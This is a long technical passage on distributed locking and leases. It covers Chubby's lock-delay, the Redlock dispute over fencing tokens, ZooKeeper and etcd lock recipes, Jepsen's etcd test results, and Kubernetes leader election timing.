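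Many servers did not check sequencers, and Burrows expected widely used protocols to change slowly. For these servers, Chubby offers a lock-delay. If a holder releases its lock normally, another client can acquire it immediately. If the lock becomes free because the holder has failed or become unreachable, the master keeps it from other clients for the length of the delay. Clients can choose a delay of up to one minute. This limit prevents a faulty client from making a resource unavailable indefinitely.

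The lock-delay allows time for late requests to arrive before another client can acquire the lock. In the earlier example of a client cut off from the master, the session ends at 19 seconds, so a one-minute lock-delay keeps the lock from others until 79 seconds. The client's grace period ends at 63 seconds, so the client has 16 seconds to stop before the lock becomes available.

Burrows calls the lock-delay "imperfect" and claims only that it reduces the risk. It depends on time alone, so a sufficiently late request will still get through because the server cannot recognise it as old. The packets that took about 90 seconds to cross GitHub's network would have outlasted even the longest lock-delay, and so would a garbage collection pause of several minutes. The delay also slows every recovery from a crash, even when no request was late. Even so, HashiCorp's Consul, which also provides locks,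 still uses the method. Its documentation describes a lock-delay of up to 60 seconds and credits Chubby with the idea.

### What advisory locks leave to other services

Since Chubby's locks are advisory, a client that ignores them can still use the resource. A mandatory lock makes a file inaccessible to everyone except the holder. Burrows rejected mandatory locks partly because Chubby's locks often protect resources that other services manage, and Google would have had to modify those services extensively. Administrators also needed to inspect locked files without shutting down the programs using them. He did not think mandatory locks would prevent many errors either, because Google's developers already wrote programs that checked they held the right lock, and a faulty or malicious program can damage data in many other ways.

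The protected service must therefore check sequencers, or the holder must stop on its own when it loses the lock. *Bigtable* (Chang, Dean and colleagues, 2006) describes a large Google database that relies on holders to stop. The database divides its tables into pieces called tablets and assigns each tablet to one server at a time. When a tablet server starts, it creates a file in Chubby and acquires an exclusive lock on it. If it loses the lock, it stops serving its tablets and tries to get the lock back. If the file no longer exists, the server shuts itself down.

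Bigtable has its own master, which regularly asks each tablet server whether it still holds its lock. If a server has lost the lock or repeatedly fails to answer, the Bigtable master tries to acquire that lock itself. If it succeeds, Chubby is working and the server is either dead or having trouble reaching Chubby. The master then deletes the server's file, so the server can never serve again, and reassigns its tablets. The Bigtable master also shuts itself down if its own Chubby session expires.

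Under this procedure, the Bigtable master does not treat silence as proof of a crash. A tablet server that the master cannot reach keeps its tablets as long as it can still renew its Chubby session. A server that loses its lock must still detect the loss. It can check without sending any messages, which adds little overhead, but a long pause just after a successful check could still make the server a stale holder.

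### Outages and the habits of developers

Burrows recorded 61 outages in a sample of cells over a few weeks, about one per cell every 11 or 12 days. Fifty-two lasted less than 30 seconds and hardly affected most applications. A session can survive an outage that short because the grace period alone lasts 45 seconds. Network maintenance caused four of the nine longer outages, suspected connection problems two, software errors two, and overload one. The figures are somewhat favourable to Chubby because they count a cell as working whenever it has a master that is willing to serve, which Burrows calls optimistic, and leave out maintenance that shut down a whole data centre.

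Chang and colleagues measured how often problems with Chubby, or with the network connecting it to Bigtable, made Bigtable data unavailable. Across 14 Bigtable clusters, some data was unavailable for these reasons during an average of 0.0047 per cent of server hours, equivalent to about 25 minutes a year. In the worst cluster, the figure was 0.0326 per cent, or nearly three hours a year.

Data losses were rarer but more serious. In a few dozen cell-years, Google lost Chubby data six times, four times through errors in the database software and twice through mistakes by operators installing upgrades meant to prevent those errors. Chandra and colleagues describe a particularly bad case after the first release of their new database. The release had ten times as many worker threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) as the old system, and under load they left too little processor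 time for other essential threads. The master timed out, and its clients all moved to a new master at once, which overwhelmed it and made it fail too. An operator then tried to restore the old version of Chubby but accidentally used an old copy of the data, and 15 hours of data were lost before anyone noticed. Chubby keeps its lock generation numbers in the same database, so restoring an old copy could also cause it to reuse numbers, and sequencers are reliable only if those numbers never decrease.

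Burrows was as concerned about how developers used Chubby as about faults in the service itself. He chose locks partly because programmers already knew them, but he writes that those who think they know how to use locks "are usually wrong", especially in distributed systems. Few developers considered what happens when one machine fails and the others keep running. Developers also tended to assume that Chubby would always be available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new master. An event that should have affected one machine for a few seconds lasted about a hundred times longer and affected about a hundred times as many machines.

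The notice that a new master has taken over caused similar trouble. It was meant to make applications check for changes they might have missed, but many developers made their applications crash when it arrived. Burrows thought it might have been better to send extra file-change notices, or to make sure that no notices were lost.

Developers also confused a service that was running with one that their programs could reach. Google's global cell, which had replicas in widely separated parts of the world, was almost always up. Yet a typical client could reach the cell in its own data centre more reliably, because a network partition was more likely to cut it off from the global cell. Maintenance that shut down the local cell usually affected the client too, so the loss of Chubby made no separate difference to the client.

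Google responded by reviewing how teams planned to use Chubby and by providing libraries that shielded applications from its outages. After each outage, it also looked for ways to make applications less dependent on the service. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, reports that users still came to rely on Chubby too heavily because it failed so rarely, and that Google introduced planned outages in response. According to Marc Alvidrez, the engineer who tells the story, the company deliberately shuts down the global cell in any quarter in which real failures have not already brought its availability down to the target. Teams whose services cannot run without Chubby then find out soon after adding the dependency.

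## The Redlock dispute and fencing tokens

Many programmers make locks with Redis, a popular data store that keeps its contents in memory. The Redlock algorithm spreads such a lock over several Redis servers so that clients can still rely on it when one server crashes. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, designed the algorithm. In the post that first proposed it, he wrote that some people thought Redis was a great basis for locks, that others thought it was totally unsafe, and that both were basically right.

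In February 2016, Kleppmann argued that nobody should use Redlock where a lock failure could damage data. The next day, antirez (2016) published a defence. Some of their arguments are about Redlock itself, but others apply to every lock that expires.

### How Redlock works

Valkey, a fork of Redis, publishes a version of the Redis page on Redlock. The page starts with a lock on one server. To take the lock, a client creates a key only if it doesn't already exist, and the server deletes the key after a set time, such as 30 seconds. The key's value is a long random string that the client generates for this lock alone. To release the lock, the client asks the server to delete the key only if it still contains that string. Without this check, a client that stalled for more than 30 seconds could delete a lock that now belonged to another client.

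If the server crashes, nobody can acquire the lock. Adding a replica does not solve this safely, because Redis and Valkey replicate asynchronously. If the server crashes just after client A acquires the lock, the replica may take over without having received A's key, and client B can then acquire the lock as well.

Redlock instead uses several servers, usually five, that do not communicate with each other:

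1. The client reads its clock.
2. It asks each server to create the key, with the same random string and the same term. For a 10-second term, it waits only about 5 to 50 milliseconds for each reply, so that a dead server does not hold it up.
3. It reads its clock again and calculates how long this took.
4. If at least three servers created the key and the time taken is less than the term, the client holds the lock. It may use the lock for the term minus the time taken, minus an allowance for clock drift.
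5. Otherwise, it asks all five servers to delete the key, including any that seemed not to have created it, and tries again after a random delay. Without this delay, competing clients might keep dividing the five keys among themselves so that none of them got three.

If the term is 10 seconds, the requests take 0.2 seconds and the drift allowance is 0.1 seconds, the client may work for 9.7 seconds. Every server creates its key after the client first reads its clock, so all the keys should last at least that long, and no other client can create three keys in the meantime. Like a V workstation, the client counts the term from before its first request. Valkey's page cites Gray and Cheriton for similar systems that depend on limited clock drift.

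If a server restarts without its data, two clients can hold the same lock. For example, if client 1 holds keys on three of five servers and one of those three restarts empty, three servers are free and client 2 can acquire the lock too. By default, Valkey saves its data to disk once a second, so a power failure can erase a recent key. An operator can make the server save every change before replying, which is slower, or keep a crashed server out of service for slightly longer than the longest term. The V file server's delay after a restart works the same way as the second method. According to antirez, this delay lets a few Redis servers process hundreds of thousands of locks a second without using their disks. But if three of the five servers crash, no client can acquire any lock until the delay is over.

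### Efficiency and correctness

Kleppmann distinguishes locks by what would happen if they failed. Some locks are for efficiency and stop two machines from doing the same work. If one fails, the owner may pay Amazon five cents more for computing, or a user may get the same email twice. Other locks are for correctness, and their failure could corrupt a file or cause a patient to get the wrong dose of a drug.

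Kleppmann recommends a single Redis server for locks used only for efficiency, with a clear note in the code that the lock is approximate. For locks needed for correctness, he recommends fencing tokens and a consensus system such as ZooKeeper, a coordination service somewhat like Chubby. He considers Redlock too heavyweight for the first purpose and not safe enough for the second.

The distinction is useful, but some locks fall in between. If repeating a job wastes a night of computing, an operator might reasonably run five servers to make repeats less frequent. Antirez had similar users in mind, since he wanted to move people from a single server to something more reliable but still simple and fast. He also rejected Kleppmann's conclusion that Redlock is unsuitable where mutual exclusion must hold, and most of the dispute is about that claim.

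### A pause between the check and the write

Kleppmann's example program updates a shared file while holding a lock, as worker A does. He calls this code broken even if the lock service is perfect, because the client can become a stale holder if it pauses.

Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Suppose a client has a 10-second lease and checks it at 9 seconds. One second is left, which is normally more than enough for a write. Immediately after the check, the operating system suspends the program for 20 seconds. When the program resumes at 29 seconds, it performs the write, although the lease expired at 10 seconds. A second check would catch this pause, but the program could also pause after that check.

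Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, which explains the design of the company's own lock, calls this mistake the check-then-act fallacy. The mistake is possible even right after a program acquires the lock, because the program may have lost it by the next line of code. Checking the lock just before writing makes errors rarer, which may be enough for a lock used only for efficiency. When correctness depends on the lock, the resource itself has to combine the check and the write in one step.

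Programs written in a language without garbage collection can still pause, and Kleppmann lists several other causes. The program may need data that the operating system has moved from memory to disk, or its disk may be a storage service reached over a busy network. Too many programs may be competing for the processor. Someone may also accidentally send the program a signal that suspends it. He notes that HBase, an open-source database modelled on Bigtable, used to have this problem with pauses.

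### Tokens 33 and 34

Kleppmann proposes sending a fencing token with every write. In his example, client 1 acquires the lock with token 33 and pauses until its lease has expired. Client 2 acquires the lock with token 34 and writes to the file, and the storage server records 34 as the highest token it has processed. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the server rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

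A file server without its own Chubby session checks sequencers in the same way. The server needs no clock, because it only has to check whether a client with a later grant has already written.

Redlock does not produce fencing tokens. Its random strings are unique but have no order. Kleppmann considers adding a counter, but a counter on one Redis server would be lost if that server failed, and counters on several servers could get out of step. He suspects that generating the tokens would itself require a consensus algorithm.

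In reply, antirez argues that a store that can reject old tokens must be linearizable, meaning that it behaves as if there were one copy of the data and each operation took effect at a single moment. Such a store could also keep a counter, and each client could take a number from it after acquiring a Redlock lock.

A client can take its fencing token from a counter in the store if it takes the number first and then checks that its lock is still valid. If the check succeeds, the client got its number before anyone else could acquire the lock, so every later holder gets a higher one. A pause after the check does no harm, because the client keeps the same number. If the client checked first, it could pause, lose the lock, and then take a higher number than the current holder's. The store then provides the reliable counter that Kleppmann thought Redlock would need consensus to implement.

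The other proposal from antirez uses the random string and no counter. Before starting work, the client writes its string into the resource. It then reads the data and prepares a change, which the resource accepts only if another client hasn't replaced the string in the meantime. But the resource must compare the string and make the change in one step, and antirez says that most shared resources are not stores that can do this.

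He also finds it hard to think of a use for ordered tokens. One use is protecting a job that makes two writes. Suppose client 1 acquires the lock and pauses before writing its string. Its lock expires, and client 2 acquires the lock, writes its own string and makes the first of two changes. Client 1 then resumes and writes its string, so the resource rejects client 2's second change and the job is left half done. With numbered tokens, the resource would have rejected client 1 because it had already received client 2's higher number, 34.

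### Resources that cannot check a token

The most important objection from antirez is that people need locks mainly when they have no other control over the resource. A program may call an outside company's service or move a physical object, and neither can compare fencing tokens. He writes that "you already lost" if two clients act on such a resource at once.

Antirez is right about this, and fencing is more limited than Kleppmann suggests when he calls the check "not particularly hard". But that limit does not make Redlock safe for these resources. A client that pauses after acquiring the lock can act after its lease has expired, whichever service granted the lease, and antirez accepts that every lock with automatic expiry has this problem. The owner of such a resource can either accept an occasional overlap or use a lock that never expires, which gives up liveness.

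Antirez questions the need for a strong lock when the resource can check tokens. If the store rejects conflicting writes, he argues, a weak lock that prevents most wasted work should be enough. This is largely true for a change to a single record. A job with several writes benefits more from the lock, which gives other clients a reason to wait until the job is finished, while the token keeps an earlier holder from writing in the middle. The safety of the data still depends on the tokens and the store's check. The argument also weakens the case for Redlock, because if a weak lock is enough, a single Redis server, which Kleppmann recommends for efficiency locks, may be enough.

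### A clock that jumps

Kleppmann's other main criticism is that Redlock depends on timing even while deciding who holds the lock. His first scenario has five servers, A to E. The table shows which client's key each server holds.

| Event | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 acquires the lock but cannot reach D or E | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| C's clock jumps forward, so its key expires early | 1 | 1 | none | none | none |
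| Client 2 acquires the lock but cannot reach A or B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both clients now act as if they hold the lock. The two majorities share server C, but this overlap prevents a conflict only if C keeps client 1's key for as long as client 1 relies on it. A forward clock jump can also defeat the delayed restart by making the server end its wait too early.

Redis measured expiry with the computer's time-of-day clock, which can jump. An administrator can change it by hand, and NTP, which sets clocks over a network, can move it suddenly if the error is large. To antirez, these are mistakes in running the servers. He says administrators should leave the clock alone and configure NTP to spread its corrections over a longer period. He compares changing the clock to overwriting a consensus system's log, which would also break the system.

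The comparison is a little unfair, because a sudden clock correction, unlike damage to a log, can be part of normal operation. But antirez also agreed that Redis should use a monotonic clock, which only runs forward and is unaffected by changes to the time of day, and he promised to make the change within weeks. With such a clock, Redlock only needs the servers to measure short intervals with a limited error, not to agree on the time. He considers this realistic, because a computer can always read its own clock, whereas a GPS receiver may lose its signal.

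His example is a process that counts 5 seconds with an error of at most 10 per cent. Redlock can tolerate this error only with a large enough allowance. If both clocks can be wrong by 10 per cent in opposite directions, the drift margin formula requires the holder of a 10-second lease to stop after 8.2 seconds on its own clock. antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on his site, recommends subtracting 1 to 2 per cent, which covers an error of at most about 1 per cent in each clock.

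Kleppmann contrasts Redlock with consensus algorithms, which never make a wrong decision, however wrong the clocks are. But a lock service that uses consensus to record its holders still needs a clock to decide when a lease is over. If the clock of Chubby's master jumped forward, the master could give a lock to client 2 while client 1 was still relying on it. Redlock sometimes tolerates clock jumps better. If client 1 had acquired keys on all five servers, three clocks would have to jump before client 2 could get a majority. The greater advantage of a consensus service is that it can number its grants reliably, so the resource can recognise client 1's late writes.

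### A pause before the replies arrive

In Kleppmann's second scenario, client 1 asks all five servers for the lock, and each creates the key. While the replies are on their way, client 1 pauses for garbage collection. The keys expire, and client 2 acquires the lock on all five servers. Client 1 then resumes, reads the replies its operating system had buffered, and treats the lock as acquired.

The second clock reading prevents this, as antirez points out. If the term is 10 seconds and the pause lasted 15, client 1 calculates that more than 15 seconds have passed since it started and discards the lock. The same check catches network delays, so Redlock tolerates message delays of any length while a client is acquiring the lock. This scenario is therefore not a valid objection to Redlock as specified. Kleppmann later acknowledged that antirez's reply contained some good points, without naming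 them, but stood by his conclusions.

Client 1 can still write after its lease has expired if it pauses after the second clock reading. This is the same problem as a pause between the check and the write, and it also affects locks from a consensus system. Antirez recommends that clients of other lock services also read the clock before and after acquiring a lock, because any server's reply granting the lock can arrive after the lease has expired.

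Kleppmann concludes that Redlock is correct only in a synchronous system, with known limits on network delay, process pauses and clock error. This is accurate for protecting a resource without fencing, but too strong for acquiring the lock, which needs only limited clock error and servers that do not forget their keys. Neither Kleppmann nor antirez measured how often these failures happen. Kleppmann doubted that Redlock would survive Jepsen, a series of tests that deliberately cause faults, and antirez said he would welcome such a test.

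### Current advice on Redlock

Valkey's version of the documentation still describes Redlock as safer than a lock on a single server and lists about 20 implementations. It now has a disclaimer that links to both sides of the dispute and advises readers to use fencing tokens with any distributed lock, especially for long jobs. According to the disclaimer, Valkey still does not use a monotonic clock for expiry, so a shift in the wall clock could allow more than one process to acquire the lock. Valkey marks the whole page as under review and likely to contain errors.

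Antirez's advice has moved closer to Kleppmann's. In a later page, part of a collection of Redis guides for AI coding agents, he recommends fencing tokens for critical applications and consensus systems such as ZooKeeper or etcd for anyone who needs absolute correctness. He acknowledges that Redlock's random strings do not provide an order and still warns that clock jumps can make the lock unsafe. He lists preventing duplicate jobs and choosing a leader as suitable uses, but Redlock is reasonable for choosing a leader only if two leaders can overlap for a while without doing damage.

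Other pages are less cautious. The glossary published by Redis, the company behind the software, says that Redlock "aims to provide strong consistency guarantees" and does not mention fencing tokens. A programmer who read only that page could easily conclude that Redlock is safe to use when correctness depends on the lock, which Kleppmann disputes.

Redisson is a widely used Java library for Redis and Valkey that used to include Redlock. Redisson's *What Is the Redlock Algorithm?* concludes that both sides effectively agree on using fencing tokens when correctness depends on a lock. This fits antirez's later page better than his 2016 reply, which called tokens an unrealistic solution. Redisson's *Locks and synchronizers* describes the library's locks as advisory and offers a separate "Fenced Lock" for protecting an outside resource from stale lock holders.

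### How an update can still be lost

In the example of tokens 33 and 34, client 2's write arrives before client 1's delayed write. The result is different if client 1's write arrives first.

Suppose two clients each want to add an entry to a file. Client 1 acquires the lock with token 33, reads the file and pauses. Its lease expires, and client 2 acquires the lock with token 34 and reads the same file. Client 1 then resumes and writes the file back with its entry added. The storage server has not yet received a token higher than 33, so it accepts the write. Client 2 then adds its entry to the copy it read earlier and writes that back with token 34. The server accepts this write too, and client 1's entry is lost.

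The server applied the rule correctly both times, and the tokens kept the two writes in order. But client 2 based its write on old data, and the number 34 contains no information about what client 2 had read. The result is the same lost entry that the two workers' lock was supposed to prevent.

This is possible because, as Hazelcast describes, the storage server keeps accepting the old holder's requests until the new holder contacts it. Hazelcast therefore requires each new holder to send its token to every outside service before doing anything that has an effect there. Client 2 has to register its token even before it reads the file. If the server processes client 1's late write before the registration, client 2 reads a file that includes client 1's entry. If the write comes after the registration, the server rejects it because 33 is lower than 34. Client 2 can also send its token with the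 read, as long as the server records the token before returning the data.

The other solution is to make each write conditional on the version the client read. The server gives the file a new version number after every change and accepts a write only if it is based on the current version. If both clients read version 7, the first write to arrive creates version 8, and the server rejects the other. The table compares the three rules when client 1's late write arrives first.

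| Step | Token checked on writes only | Token registered before reading | Write conditional on version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 2 reads the file | Gets version 7 | Registers 34, then gets version 7 | Gets version 7 |
| Client 1's late write arrives | Accepted | Rejected, because 33 is below 34 | Accepted; the file becomes version 8 |
| Client 2's write arrives | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected; client 2 reads version 8 and tries again |
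| Result | Client 1's entry is lost without an error | Client 1 gets an error and knows its entry is missing | The file contains both entries |

The version rule does not need a lock, and it accepts the write from whichever client writes first, even a stale holder. This is fine for adding entries to one file, but less suitable for a job that covers several files, because a stale holder can still change a file that the current holder has not yet read or does not intend to write. Registering the token with each server at the start of the job keeps earlier holders out of all the files. A job can use both methods.

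Hazelcast also describes a case in which a client returns with a new token and old data. Many locks are reentrant, meaning a program that already holds the lock can acquire it again elsewhere in its code. Suppose client 1 reads a file under token 33 and pauses. Client 2 acquires the lock with token 34, changes the file and releases the lock. Client 1 resumes, requests the lock again and receives token 35, since the lock is free. If it then writes a change based on what it read under token 33, the server accepts the write because no token is higher than 35, and the write overwrites client 2's change.

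Hazelcast's lock reports an error in this situation, so the program can detect that it lost the lock in between. With other locks, the program can compare its old token with the new one and discard what it has read if they differ. A write conditional on the file's version would also fail, because client 2 had changed the file.

### What fencing requires

The tokens must keep rising even after failures. If the lock service crashed and issued 34 a second time, the storage server could not tell the two holders apart. If the service went back to 20, the storage server would reject every new holder until the numbers caught up. Hazelcast stores its locks and tokens with Raft, a consensus algorithm, so they survive as long as a majority of the servers does. Restoring an old backup could still repeat numbers, as it could in Chubby.

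The resource must check the token and carry out the request in a single atomic step. Otherwise, the gap between check and action moves from the client to the server. One part of the server might accept token 33, pause while another part processes a write with token 34, and then carry out the older write. The resource must also save the highest token it has received, because if it restarted with no record of 34, it would accept 33 again. If the resource has several replicas, they must all agree on whether to accept a token.

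Finally, every request that can change the resource must pass this check. An old version of the program that sends no token, or a maintenance script that writes directly to the disks, can bypass it. If a job changes a database and then sends an email through another service, a check in the database does not stop a stale holder from sending the email.

Fencing also does not undo writes that the resource has already accepted. If client 1 completes two of its five writes before client 2 registers a higher token, the server will reject the other three but keep the first two. Client 2 then has to detect the unfinished job and complete or undo it, unless the server can apply all five writes atomically.

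## ZooKeeper, etcd and Kubernetes: documented guarantees and test results

Kleppmann recommended ZooKeeper with fencing tokens for locks that protect data, and antirez later recommended ZooKeeper or etcd. Both services keep a small amount of data on several replicas and put all changes in a single order, so they can number their grants reliably. Neither can make a separate file server check those numbers. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, stores its records in etcd and uses another kind of lease to choose leaders among its components.

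### ZooKeeper sessions

ZooKeeper arranges its data in a tree of nodes. A client connects to one of the servers and opens a session with the service. As in Chubby, the session acts as a single lease for everything the client holds. The client requests a session timeout, and the servers grant one between 2 and 20 ticks long, according to Apache's *ZooKeeper Programmer's Guide*. The operator sets the length of a tick, and with 2-second ticks the timeout is between 4 and 40 seconds. Every request from the client renews the session, and an idle client sends pings to renew it.

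A client can make a node ephemeral, which means the servers delete it when the client's session ends. It can also make a node sequential, in which case ZooKeeper adds a ten-digit counter to the node's name, and each new child of the same parent gets a higher number.

When a ZooKeeper client loses its connection, its library tries the other servers. If it reaches one before the session timeout, the session continues and the client keeps its ephemeral nodes. Otherwise the session expires. Only the servers can expire a session, and they cannot notify a client they cannot reach.

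Suppose worker A holds a lock, the timeout is 10 seconds, and a partition cuts A off just after a ping. After 10 seconds, the servers expire A's session and delete its nodes, so worker B can acquire the lock. If the partition lasts 25 seconds, A spends the last 15 seconds without the lock but can detect only that it is disconnected. It receives notice that its session has expired when it reconnects.

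A Chubby client treats its session as expired when its own grace period runs out. A ZooKeeper client stays disconnected for as long as the partition lasts, so the program has to decide when to stop. The guide advises programs to act conservatively while disconnected. For a lock holder, the cautious choice is to stop work immediately, but then every brief network fault interrupts the work. The holder could instead run a timer from the moment it sent its last successful ping and stop shortly before the timeout.

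The guide also warns against opening a new session just because the client was disconnected. A client that did so while waiting for a lock could be queued behind its own old node until the old session timed out.

### The ZooKeeper lock recipe

ZooKeeper's basic operations do not include a lock. Apache ZooKeeper's *ZooKeeper Recipes and Solutions* explains how clients can make one from ephemeral sequential nodes:

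1. The client creates an ephemeral sequential node under a parent node that represents the lock.
2. It lists the parent's children. If its own node has the lowest number, it holds the lock.
3. Otherwise, it asks ZooKeeper to notify it when the node just ahead of its own disappears.
4. When that node is gone, it returns to step 2.

The client releases the lock by deleting its node. A waiting client has to repeat step 2 because the node ahead may have belonged to another waiting client whose session expired. Since each client watches only one node, a release wakes one client instead of the whole queue.

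An earlier version of the recipe could leave the queue stuck. A server might create the node and then crash before sending the node's name to the client. The client's session and the node would survive, but the client would not know which node was its own. It might then create a second node and wait behind the first. Apache ZooKeeper's *Documentation for Lock recipe has major flaw* records the correction, in which the client puts a unique identifier in the node's name so that it can search for the node after reconnecting.

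The claim in the recipe's introduction that at any moment "no two clients think they hold the same lock" is true only of ZooKeeper's own records. In the example of the 25-second partition, there can be 15 seconds when A and B both think they hold the lock, unless A has stopped by itself.

A file server cannot reliably identify the current holder by querying ZooKeeper, because a ZooKeeper server may answer a read with older data. According to the guide, a client's view is guaranteed to be current only to within roughly tens of seconds. The file server therefore needs a token with each request.

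In ZooKeeper, the sequence number in the node's name and the czxid, the number of the transaction that created the node, can each serve as a fencing token, although the guide does not describe them as such. A client gets both numbers when it joins the queue, before it holds the lock. Clients acquire the lock in queue order, so each holder's numbers are higher than the previous holder's.

The czxid is a safer token than the sequence number because transaction numbers cover every change in the service. The sequence counter belongs to the parent node and restarts if the parent is deleted and recreated under the same name. ZooKeeper can automatically delete some kinds of parent once they are empty. The lock node's version number doesn't work as a token because it counts changes only to that node, and every client creates a new node.

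### Leases and revisions in etcd

In etcd, a lease is a separate object that a client requests before it stores anything. The request includes the lease's term in seconds, which etcd calls the time to live (TTL). etcd's API documentation describes this number as advisory, since the server chooses the actual term and returns it with the lease's ID. The client can then attach keys (named entries in the store) to the lease. One lease can cover many keys, but each key can have only one lease. Keep-alive messages renew the lease. If it expires or is revoked, etcd deletes all the keys attached to it.

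The client library sends the keep-alives and passes the replies to the program through a channel. According to etcd's *lease.go*, the library closes this channel if it cannot handle an interruption. A program that ignores the channel may keep working after its lease has expired.

A lease may also last longer than its term. Red Hat's *RFE*, a feature request, tentatively states that the timers restart when etcd's replicas elect a new leader. This resembles Chubby's allowance for a new master, and would delay the next holder without endangering the current one.

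etcd increments a cluster-wide counter, the revision, with every change to its data. It stores each key's creation revision and the revision of its last change. To acquire a lock, a client creates a key attached to its lease and waits until no key for the same lock has a lower creation revision. The creation revision can therefore serve as a fencing token, unlike the key's version number, which resets to zero when etcd deletes the key.

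A client can also make a change to etcd's own data conditional. An etcd transaction has a list of conditions, one set of operations to perform if they all hold, and another to perform if any fails. Suppose worker A reads a list stored in etcd, last changed at revision 120, and wants to add an entry. Its transaction can require that A's lock key still exists and that the list has not changed since revision 120. If A's lease has expired, etcd has deleted the lock key, so the first condition fails and etcd does not add the entry.

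Because etcd manages both the lock and the list, it can check the lock and change the list in a single step. The check therefore works even if B has not yet sent any requests, unlike a token check by a separate storage server.

### Jepsen's test of etcd 3.4.3

Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (January 2020) reported on tests that deliberately caused faults in etcd while clients were using it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the etcd project, paid for the work, and the etcd team cooperated.

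Jepsen ran etcd on clusters of five machines. It crashed and paused random machines, and sometimes the leader specifically. Its partitions isolated single machines, split the cluster into a majority and a minority, or left overlapping majorities that could not all communicate with each other. It also moved clocks by up to hundreds of seconds, sometimes back and forth within milliseconds, and added and removed cluster members. The table lists the workloads.

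| Workload | What the clients did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Read, wrote and conditionally changed single keys at random | No errors |
| Set | Added numbers to a set in one key while other clients read it | No stale reads or lost updates |
| Append | Read and extended lists in several keys within transactions | No errors |
| Watch | Followed the changes to one key, reconnecting every few seconds | Every change arrived in order, apart from an undocumented rule about revision 0 |
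| Lock | Acquired and released locks at random | Several clients held the same lock at once |
| Lock and outside data | Used a lock to protect a set in memory, outside etcd | Lost updates |
| Lock and etcd data | Changed a set in etcd through transactions that checked the lock key | The lock check kept the updates separate |

The key-value operations stayed strictly serializable through every fault that Jepsen introduced. Strict serializability means that transactions behave as if they ran one at a time, in an order that matches real time.

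With lease terms of 1, 2 or 3 seconds, two clients usually held the same lock within a few minutes, even in a healthy cluster with no injected faults. Pauses and partitions made this happen sooner.

Jepsen measured how many updates were lost when five processes used etcd's lock to protect a shared set held in memory. Each update read the set, waited about a second and wrote it back with one number added. The leases lasted 2 seconds, and Jepsen paused processes every 5 seconds. At the end, about 18 per cent of the updates that clients had recorded as successful were missing. This is the same kind of loss as in the example of the two workers, on a larger scale. Because the test used very short leases and frequent pauses, the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

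An implementation bug in etcd 3.4.3 made the result worse. Suppose A holds the lock while B and C wait for it in that order. B's lease expires during the wait, so etcd deletes B's key. When A releases the lock, etcd notifies B that it holds the lock without rechecking B's lease. C finds no earlier key, so it acquires the lock too. The etcd developers fixed this by adding the missing check.

According to Jepsen, this check, longer lease terms and careful tuning can make overlaps rarer but cannot rule them out, because a holder can keep working after its lock expires. The 18 per cent includes losses from both the bug and this limitation, and Jepsen did not report how much each contributed.

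Etcd transactions that checked the lock key were safe. For resources outside etcd, Jepsen recommends sending the lock key's revision with every request as a fencing token. With either method, a job that needs several transactions or requests can still stop halfway.

### etcd's response and current documentation

The etcd team accepted the findings about locks. It wrote that an etcd lock safely guarantees mutual exclusion only inside etcd's keyspace, in transactions that check revisions. Outside etcd, the guarantee is weaker and depends on timing. By 30 January 2020, the team had listed the bug as fixed and the lock documentation as work in progress.

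The current documentation, a draft for version 3.8, states more bluntly that etcd's lock functions "cannot be used as mutual exclusion mechanism by themselves" and keep the name "lock" for historical reasons. It describes leases as an optimisation that reduces the number of transactions that fail because another client acted first. A resource outside etcd has to provide its own version check. The same page nevertheless lists "APIs for safe distributed shared locks" among etcd's improvements over ZooKeeper, so someone who reads only that comparison could wrongly conclude that the locks guarantee mutual exclusion by themselves.

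A separate page on etcd's guarantees lists strict serializability for key-value operations. For leases, it states only that they expire after their TTL and that users need to understand the properties of leases before building locks from them.

etcd's source code includes a small demonstration that reproduces Kleppmann's example of a stale holder, in which a separate storage program rejects the late write. The demonstration uses the lease's ID as the token. That is enough for an example, but clients may choose their own lease IDs, so the IDs, unlike etcd's revisions, are not guaranteed to increase.

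Developers have continued to find faults in lease handling. The change log in SUSE's *etcd-3.6.5-bp157.2.9.1* (2025) lists a fix for renewals that returned a wrong response. The server now rechecks during a renewal that the lease still exists, a check similar to the one missing from the lock in 2020. etcd 3.7, released in July 2026, prioritizes revoking leases when the servers are overloaded, so that a dead holder's keys are deleted on time. It also renews leases faster.

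### Leader election in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs several copies of some components and lets one of them lead. The copies share a record, stored through the Kubernetes API server, that contains the leader's name and the time it last renewed its lease. The waiting copies time the lease themselves instead of relying on a server. Each one reads the record regularly, notes on its own clock when the record last changed, and tries to take over if it stays unchanged for too long.

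Kubernetes' *leaderelection.go*, the source file of the client library that does this, gives three default settings:

- The lease duration is 15 seconds. A waiting copy must see no change for this long before it takes over.
- The renewal deadline is 10 seconds. A leader that has been trying to renew for this long without success gives up.
- The retry period is 2 seconds, the interval between attempts.

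If two copies try to take over at the same moment, the API server accepts only one update, so the record names one leader at a time. An answer in the forum thread *Trying to understand Lease Lock* explains that both updates refer to the version of the record that the copies read, and the first to succeed changes that version, so the other no longer matches.

The documentation for Kubernetes' leader election library warns that the implementation "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader" and identifies fencing as the missing protection. The package's public page, pkg.go.dev's *leaderelection* (2024), carries the same warning and lists 1,279 other packages that import the package.

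Since the copies never compare times from different machines, only clock drift matters. The documentation estimates that the tolerated ratio between the fastest and slowest clocks is the lease duration divided by the renewal deadline, or 1.5 with the defaults. To tolerate a clock that runs twice as fast as another, it suggests a lease duration of 60 seconds and a renewal deadline of 30 seconds.

The real margin is smaller because, in version 0.32.3 of the library, the 10-second deadline starts with the next round of renewal attempts, about 2 seconds after the last successful renewal. A leader that loses contact just after renewing gives up after about 12 seconds, which reduces the ratio to 1.25.

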